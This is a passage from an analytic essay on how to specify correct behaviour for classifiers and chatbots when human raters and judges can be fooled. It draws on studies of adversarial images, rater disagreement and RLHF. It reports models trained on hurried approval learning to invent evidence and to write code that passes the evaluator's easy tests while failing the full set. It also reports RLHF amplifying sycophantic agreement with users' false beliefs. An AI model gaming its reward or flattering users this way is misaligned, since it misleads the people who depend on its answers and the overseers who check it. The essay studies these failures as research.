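The network in the middle row matches people exactly, but the usual robustness test counts its answer as an error. Scoring by majority vote corrects this, but it gives the same score to the network in the last row, which moved 50 points when people moved 20. The network that ignored the attack is closer to people than the one that overreacted, yet majority vote ranks it lower.

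Distance is the most informative of these scores, but it needs many raters. If the true split is 40/60 and we ask only five people, a network that matches it perfectly will appear to be 0.17 away on average because of who happened to answer. With 51 people, the figure is about 0.05. The three raters in the CIFAR-10 study of invalid images would have been far too few.

A network's 60% probability for "cat" may also not mean the same thing as 60% of viewers choosing "cat". The viewers may all be unsure, or six in ten may be certain it's a cat while the rest are certain it's a dog. Networks trained on ordinary labels aren't trained to predict either kind of uncertainty. A large distance between the network's probabilities and the viewers' choices may therefore reflect what the network was trained to output as much as how the picture affects it.

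Leaving out disputed pictures can inflate a model's score. Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, generated new pictures of house numbers and had five workers label each one. In groups of pictures that a classifier mostly misread, an average of 67% of workers chose the most common label, compared with 83% in other groups. The margins of error are wide, but if this pattern is general, keeping only the pictures that enough raters agree on removes a larger share of a model's errors than of its successes. The number of raters also affects which pictures are kept. If people in general would split 40/60 on a picture, it has a 42% chance of reaching 70% agreement with five raters, but only about 8% with 51. Anyone who excludes pictures should therefore report how many they excluded and how the model labeled them.

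A test can also let the model abstain. Suppose we compare its answer with that of one randomly chosen viewer, and it gets 1 point for a match, loses 3 for a mismatch and gets 0 for "unsure". Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of a match is above 75%. On the attacked picture, "dog" earns on average

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so "unsure" is the better answer. The network that matches people would abstain. The one that is 90% sure would expect to gain 0.6 points, so it would answer "dog" and on average lose 0.6. This penalises its overconfidence, which majority vote misses. The size of the penalty is our choice, however, and a model that always abstains never loses a point, so the score means little unless we also know how often the model answered.

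Human raters need a similar option. Slack and colleagues gave their raters a "None of the above" button but discarded those answers. If three of five people say a picture shows nothing recognisable, discarding their answers leaves the other two to decide its label.

### Following a rule or recording opinions

The scoring rules above take the raters' answers as given, but a researcher can also change how much raters disagree by changing the instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, which asks people to apply a written rule, from descriptive annotation, which records their own views.

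To demonstrate the difference, the researchers randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Do the criteria for hate speech apply? Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
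| Same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking people to apply criteria made no difference on its own to how much they agreed. They agreed only when they had detailed guidelines. Their agreement doesn't make the guidelines right, because people who reject them could still follow them consistently. Writing the guidelines down does let anyone see the standard and object to it. No guidelines cover every case, so raters fill the gaps with their own judgement.

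Recording raters' views is better for finding out what the public thinks, but it takes many more raters, and they have to resemble that public. It also makes mistakes hard to recognise, because a disagreement may reflect a sincere difference of opinion or a slip. When raters follow a written rule, disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear.

Image tests rarely specify whether the answer should follow a rule or report what the viewer sees. "Name the animal that was photographed, even if someone has altered the picture" is a rule, and so is "If there are two objects, name the larger one". "What do you see?" calls for a report. The first rule would justify using the inherited label for our cat, even if most viewers now see a dog. The question would justify using the human label distribution. A written rule could also settle many of the ImageNet cases with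 several right labels, but it wouldn't help people see what an unclear picture shows.

### Letting a chosen jury decide

When raters disagree because they hold different norms, a majority vote lets the largest group decide. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, calls pooling labels a normative choice because it can erase minority views. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose making that choice openly. They also object to reporting only the distribution of labels, because someone deciding whether to remove a comment needs to know who disagrees, not only how many.

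Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The person running the classifier then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's answer and reports the verdict of the typical jury. It can also show how often another jury with the same makeup would have reached a different verdict.

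Gordon and colleagues trained their jury model on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of more than 17,000. Pairs of annotators who rated the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic 35.9% of the time. When 18 moderators of online communities chose the makeup of their own juries, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the dataset, and 14% of the classifications changed.

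No real jury meets, so the result depends on how well the system predicts each juror's answer. On a five-step toxicity scale, its predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 steps on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of this general type make larger errors for annotators who disagree more with the rest, and that more labels from an annotator didn't reliably help. This is a serious limitation because the main reason to specify a jury is to include people whom the majority would outvote.

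For pictures, the obvious use of a jury is to choose raters who know the subject. Gordon and colleagues mention giving more weight to doctors with particular training when doctors disagree about a scan. Slack and colleagues did something similar informally when they labelled German traffic signs themselves, because they doubted that ordinary workers knew the 43 types. It's harder to say who belongs on a jury for cats and dogs, but the mix of raters could affect the answer there too. Wei and colleagues found that their participants fell into eight groups, with members of each group reading unclear digits in similar ways.

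### The same models with different raters

Recent studies have measured how much the choice of raters matters. None of them used adversarial images, so they show that the choice can matter, but not how much it would affect a robustness leaderboard.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts' and ordinary paid workers' judgments of which of two AI-written answers was better. Jha used only the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two workers. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet both groups' judgments produced the same ranking of the six AI models.

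The ranking was stable partly because there were so few models. Switching raters typically moved a model's score by about 2 percentage points. With ten evenly spaced models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places, and with twenty it is almost certain. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 98 networks, and the best known robust accuracies of the top two differ by 0.61 points. People probably agree more about animals than about which answer is better, so new raters should move these scores less, but even a small shift could reorder the top networks.

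How the raters' answers are combined also matters. *STABLEVAL* (2026) re-ranked six AI models using random subsets of the available raters, who had all agreed on only 16.6% of the responses. Majority vote gave the least stable rankings of the three methods tested. A method that estimates each rater's reliability gave more stable ones.

The choice of labels doesn't always change a model's score much. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026), a language model generally scored higher against the agreed labels of two raters than against one randomly chosen rater, but mostly by a modest amount. But in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team labeled the same 90 items, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that nobody should quote such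 a result without naming the rater.

Using an AI model as the rater doesn't avoid the choice. The three AI judges Jha tested all agreed more with the ordinary workers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. In the study of 90 items, two leading AI models from different companies had an agreement score of 0.60 with each other, far higher than the two human raters had, but no model agreed reliably with either human. Agreement among AI judges is therefore poor evidence that they would agree with people.

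*Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends reporting how much raters agree, how their answers are distributed across the labels, what training they received and what interface they used. For attacked images, the viewing time and the list of permitted answers also belong in the report, because both affected the results of the experiments described earlier.

### When most people make the same mistake

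A human label distribution records what people answered, including their mistakes. If everyone who sees the two lines with arrowheads says that one is longer, the distribution is unanimous and wrong. A network that reproduces it has a distance of 0 from the human distribution, while a network that gets the lengths right has a distance of 1.

Adding raters cannot correct the label when most people misread the image for the same reason. If the CIFAR-10 annotators' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of nine would be right about 99% of the time. But Liu and colleagues found that different annotators sometimes chose the same wrong class for an image. Estimating each rater's reliability from their agreement with the others has the same weakness, because if only one person is right, that person gets the least weight.

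Sometimes we want a model to predict the mistakes people share. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could use them to predict what nearby human drivers will do. The car also has to identify what is actually on the road, and for that task it should ignore those mistakes. The two tasks need different scores, even if they use the same pictures.

No outside check can settle what an altered picture now shows. When most raters give the same answer, we can't tell from their answers alone whether they share a mistake or are correctly describing the new picture.

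## How should correct behaviour be specified if the judges can be fooled?

"Give the answer people would give" is a poor specification if a whole panel can misread the same picture. It also leaves open which people, how long they may look and what question they are answering. A usable specification states:

- which question the system has to answer
- who or what judges the answer
- how much time and information the judge gets
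- how to combine the answers of several judges
- what the system should do when there is no answer
- which changes to the input must leave the output alone
- which changes must alter the output

The usual robustness test covers only part of this list. It uses the inherited label in place of a judge and the perturbation budget to define which changes must not affect the output, but it doesn't specify the last item.

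### A sign, a mole and a post

Here is one way to complete the list for a stop sign with stickers on it, a photograph of a mole and a post that may be abusive.

| | Stop sign with stickers | Photographed mole | Possibly abusive post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which sign legally applies here? | Is the mole cancerous? | Does the post break the site's rules? |
| Judge | The road authority's records | A biopsy, or the patient's later health | Reviewers applying a written policy that the people affected helped to write |
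| Time and information | No time limit, and a visit to the site | Weeks or years, and tissue as well as the photograph | Enough time to read the whole conversation |
| Combining answers | One official record | A second pathologist if the first is unsure | A vote among reviewers, then an appeal |
| No answer | Slow down and prepare to stop | Refer the patient to a doctor | Pass the post to a person |
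| Must leave the output alone | Stickers, dirt, shade | Lighting, choice of camera, retouching | Odd spellings that readers see through |
| Must alter the output | The authority replaces the sign | The mole becomes cancerous | New context shows that the writer quoted the abuse to condemn it |

A stop sign with stickers on it is still legally a stop sign, even if a passing driver mistakes it for something else. But in extreme cases the law does rely on an observer. Traffic codes in several US states, including Florida's, don't penalise a driver for ignoring a sign that an ordinarily observant person couldn't read. Drivers may therefore have no legal duty to obey a sign that someone has painted over completely, though a careful driver would still stop.

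When doctors don't biopsy a mole, the evidence is whether cancer appears later. Biopsy and follow-up both give the judge information that the photograph lacks.

No laboratory can test a post for abuse. A written policy at least makes it possible to say that a reviewer made a mistake, but the policy can be unfair or miss a kind of abuse that outsiders don't recognise. That is a reason to involve the people such posts target in writing the rules and in appeals.

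### What would an attacker bother to do?

Asking what someone could gain by changing an image makes it easier to decide which changes matter. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that security research should start with this question. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used roughly the rules of the usual robustness test. They then looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could notice, and couldn't find a convincing example.

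Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over, and people wear T-shirts with road signs on them. A car has to handle all of these cases, but resistance to tiny changes in pixel values helps with none of them.

Other attackers need people to recognise the picture. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who wants to get a compromising photograph of a particular person past a social media site's filter. This attacker can crop the photograph, recolour it or draw all over the background, but the victim has to stay recognisable or the harassment fails. The original label therefore stays correct even after a very large change, which a perturbation budget can't guarantee.

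Gilmer and colleagues used handwritten digits to show that the usual defence suits this case badly. They took a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and altered only the background around each digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random straight line across the picture also usually fooled it within about six attempts. Raising the limit on changes per pixel wouldn't solve this, because the permitted changes could then turn one digit into another.

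### When approval becomes the target

Many AI developers use people's judgements to train their systems as well as to evaluate them, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, the reward doesn't distinguish them either.

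The reward model stands in for the raters, much as ten networks stood in for hurried viewers in the 2018 experiment. An answer that exploits the reward model's weaknesses may also exploit the raters' weaknesses, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias among raters can grow. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of an answer y changes like this:

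new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β · r(y))

Here r(y) is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. The usual reward model sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log odds that raters prefer the first to the second.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it 10% of the time and otherwise corrects it. Raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. The difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The model then agrees 14% of the time at β = 1, 46% at β = 5, and 86% at β = 10. If raters had preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the same training at β = 5 would have reduced agreement to about 1%.

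### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training of this kind misleads real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

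The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model. The researchers noticed that the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
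| Reading, general comparisons of chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of these tests. With the first reward, the readers ended up misjudging 58.5% of the outputs, compared with 50% for random guessing. After training, the model was better at inventing evidence and at keeping its arguments for wrong answers consistent. One of its programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

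The readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward rather than training in general. Still, the models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The experiment shows that training on hurried judgements can produce a model that misleads people, but it doesn't measure how often today's chatbots mislead careful readers.

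### Raters who favour agreement, and raters who forget

The problem has since appeared in a widely used product. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias towards agreeing with users in publicly available reward models. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on the questions where it had earned the higher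 average reward, and rarer on the rest. Optimising for reward therefore strengthens whichever preference the reward model has learned, which on most of these questions was for correcting the user.

Raters may also be less sure of their choices than the data suggest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. People did not notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected.

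This suggests that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference. It doesn't mean that 91% of the raters' choices were wrong. They saw only one answer on the explanation page, and many of the pairs were probably close, since people matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some preferences deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of them reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. For the smaller of two models, reversing about 16% halved the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers.

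Ratings can favour the more misleading system. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. People rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative. A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would reward it for promoting conspiracy theories.

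### Persuasion is not an optical illusion

AI systems can now persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), AI shifted people's views on UK policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The advantage over debaters disappeared when the AI was limited to their message length and writing speed.

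How much AI persuasion changes people's views depends a great deal on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

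None of this shows that people misperceived anything. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The evidence on conspiracy theories mostly fits this account of persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief about as much as one that did try. A chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument reduced it much less. Costello and colleagues also found that a later correction could undo the effect of a misleading conversation. By contrast, someone who has measured the two lines with arrowheads and found them equal still sees one as longer.

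However, persuasion does matter for choosing a judge. If a system has spent ten minutes arguing that its answer is right, the listener's approval is no longer an independent check on that answer. The result with short, slow messages suggests limiting how much a system can say to its judge as a precaution, though Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion rather than the accuracy of people's judgements.

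### What better judging can fix

More time helps when the judge has missed a detail that is present. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. But time can't restore details that a perturbation has covered, as in some of the altered images of cats and dogs.

Independent measurement is better where it exists, because an argument or a perturbation can't change the result of a biopsy. But it has to measure the right thing. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, and a model trained to pass only the two easiest learned to write programs that looked correct.

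Some cameras can attach a digital signature to a photograph as a record of where it came from, which lets software detect later changes to the file. This record would reveal that the mole photograph had been retouched and could lead a doctor back to the original. It wouldn't reveal the stickers on the stop sign, because they were there when the camera took the picture. It also wouldn't settle what an altered picture now shows.

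Experts know more than ordinary raters, but they too can share a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more, because they already hold the belief in question. They haven't tested this, but having someone else rate the answers is an easy precaution. Replacing people with AI judges is risky. When Wu explicitly pressured such judges to change their judgments, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. Newer models may change their judgments less often, but someone would have to check.

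Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of log 1.5 would cancel the raters' bias and leave the rate of agreement at 10%. However, applying the penalty requires identifying which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, so this remedy still needs a trustworthy judge.

Finally, the system can refuse to classify a manipulated input, which Goodfellow lists among a defender's possible moves. Whether refusing helps depends on what happens next. If a camera can't read a number plate and a person then checks the photograph, someone who tampered with the plate has gained little. But if a car stops whenever it can't classify a sign confidently, an attacker can block traffic by making a sign hard to classify.

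### If nobody can consult the ideal judge

One might object that this standard relies on an ideal judge with unlimited time and perfect knowledge, whom nobody can observe. If we can't find out what that judge would say, the standard seems useless.

Even without an ideal judge, we can discover that an ordinary one is making mistakes by having a judge with some known advantage check a sample of the answers. Suppose hurried raters approve 10,000 answers. We pick 100 of these at random and give them to experts with no time limit, who find that 20 are wrong. The error rate among all the approved answers is then probably between 12% and 28%. The experts will make mistakes too, but we can check some of their answers against a measurement or a later outcome.

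Developers have to keep the sample that the experts check out of the training data. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. If developers also train on the experts' approval, the model may learn what convinces experts, and the check loses much of its value.

This reply doesn't work for a photograph of a dog that now looks like a crab to nearly everyone, because there may be no one better placed to judge what the picture shows. The specification then has to state which viewers decide the label and under what viewing conditions, chosen to suit the task.

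### Building with parts that fail

Elsayed and colleagues suggested that if adversarial examples can fool the human brain too, security researchers should perhaps stop trying to make every model robust and instead design systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are not.

Combining checks works better when they fail for different reasons. For the stop sign, a car could combine its camera with a map of known signs. If the camera misses 1% of signs, the map lacks 2%, and these failures are independent, both miss the same sign only 0.02% of the time. A sticker can fool the camera, but it can't change the map. A second camera network would add less protection, since perturbations made for one network often fool another. Similarly, a second hurried human rater may make the same mistake as the first.

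People's instructions can also be wrong or leave out something important. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, allows for this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value, and an instruction is usually the clearest evidence of that. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Model Spec also covers how earlier conversations and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants, and which instructions take priority in a conflict.

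This treats an instruction much as Goodfellow treats a human label, as good evidence of the right answer but not its definition. However, a model that looks beyond the instruction can misjudge what the person wanted. If the person's approval is the only test of its guess, the model has the same incentive to please as before. OpenAI's requirement that models stay faithful to human oversight limits the damage, but people still have to notice the mistake.

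In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the spec solid overall but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so a model or a reader can't learn from them what to do in difficult situations. Hard cases would show most clearly what OpenAI wants.
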